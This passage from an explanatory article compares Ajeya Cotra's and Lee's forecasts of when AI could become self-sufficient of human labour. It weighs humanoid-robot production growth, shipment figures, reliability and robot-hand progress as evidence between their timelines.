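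Cotra and Lee disagree much less about how clever AI will be. Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at anything a person can do remotely on a computer. According to Cotra, Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But Lee thinks robot bodies are far from ready. Once somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable copies. Even if the prototype arrived in 2036, AI wouldn't be self-sufficient until at least 2046, which matches his view that self-sufficiency couldn't plausibly come in less than 20 years.

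Lee's caution comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. This is good evidence that a working machine can spread slowly, but weaker evidence about chip factories, because Lee thinks delivering lunches wasn't very profitable, whereas AI companies badly want more chips.

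Cotra's forecast is also higher because she thinks superintelligent AI might do without most of the robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee largely discounts this route. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra would therefore have the earlier date even if they agreed about robots.

These differences reflect two readings of history, which Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. People who expect slow change point out that rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past 100 to 150 years, and that neither electricity nor computers raised that rate. People who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. Each group can also dismiss the other's forecasts, the first because it thinks someone is always predicting a revolution, and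 the second because it thinks someone is always predicting bottlenecks that turn out to be minor. Better evidence about robots would probably help more than further argument about history.

Binder's model of the robot build-out suggests that both forecasters are too confident. In his model, making more than 20 million robots takes about four years once robots can do all the work. If expert-level AI arrived in 2032 and could immediately run robots that well, the robots would be ready in about 2036, at the end of Cotra's ten years. To finish in one or two years, companies would need to have automated much of the production chain beforehand, which she expects them to do. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years seems to be based on engineering at roughly today's pace. If AI did most of the engineering, much of that delay could disappear.

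Few other people have forecast when AI will become self-sufficient. Forecasts of AGI are a poor substitute, as Cotra found on a panel in New York. About seven of the ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030, yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

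Forecasts of robot production are easier to compare. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. If that growth of 70% a year continued and no robots wore out, the total would pass 20 million around 2036 and 100 million around 2039. These dates are much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's, but the calculation doesn't cover whether the robots can do the work.

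AI 2027's forecast of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 requires far faster growth. Monthly production would have to reach nearly 190 times the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, doubling every three to four months. Robots might eventually build each other, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* predicts that this will start only once companies have deployed many capable ones. Until then, production depends on factories that people run.

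### What the robots show so far

Lee and Cotra said what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said that a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots weren't amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would like graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many robots companies make. She would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation stopped spreading through the AI production chain.

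The number of humanoid robots is rising quickly. Customers installed about 16,000 in all of 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2026, and that third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the average for the first two quarters. AgiBot, the largest maker, had made 10,000 robots by late March, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, and 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*.

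This is literally the rise that Lee said would count against him, but he was thinking of robots that could take over a growing share of human jobs, and most of these robots have not done that. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (El Diario Web, 2026) reports that less than 18% of them went to manufacturing and logistics combined in the first half of 2026, slightly less than went to guiding people around public places. The totals also include robots on wheels, which Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, refuses to call humanoid. That objection hardly affects whether AI needs people, since a robot's ability to do jobs such as replacing a pump matters more than whether it walks.

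Robot installations in 2027 will provide a better test. Counterpoint has predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will account for 72% of them, according to Mreža, about four times their share in the first half of 2026. Vedomosti reports that analysts expect more noticeable growth in these industries in the first half of 2027. Some service robots have already moved beyond trials, including some from Galbot that work in pharmacies every day. If these three industries' share stays below a fifth through 2027 while shipments keep rising, the extra robots will be weak evidence for Cotra's view.

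The evidence on reliability so far supports Lee. Tesla said in October that it had begun making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. But he also called reliability a central obstacle, and this year's robots are staying inside Tesla for testing and data collection. Makers don't seem to publish how long their humanoids run between failures, so outsiders can't plot the trend that would settle this part of the dispute.

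Robot hands have improved somewhat. International Business Times reports that the fingertips of Figure's newest humanoid can detect a force of three grams, which should help it pick things up without crushing them, a task Lee considers especially hard for robots. The fingertips still have to survive months of factory work, and the robot's software has to respond correctly to what they detect.

Politics could also slow the spread of robots into the places where AI most needs them. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds. Chinese companies make more than 97% of the world's humanoids, so shipments could keep growing even if few of the robots reach American data centres and power stations. Cotra's preferred measure, the number of people AI still needs, would reflect this, but nobody seems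 to be tracking it. To judge how much bargaining power they had left, workers would need that number and an estimate of how many other people could do their jobs.
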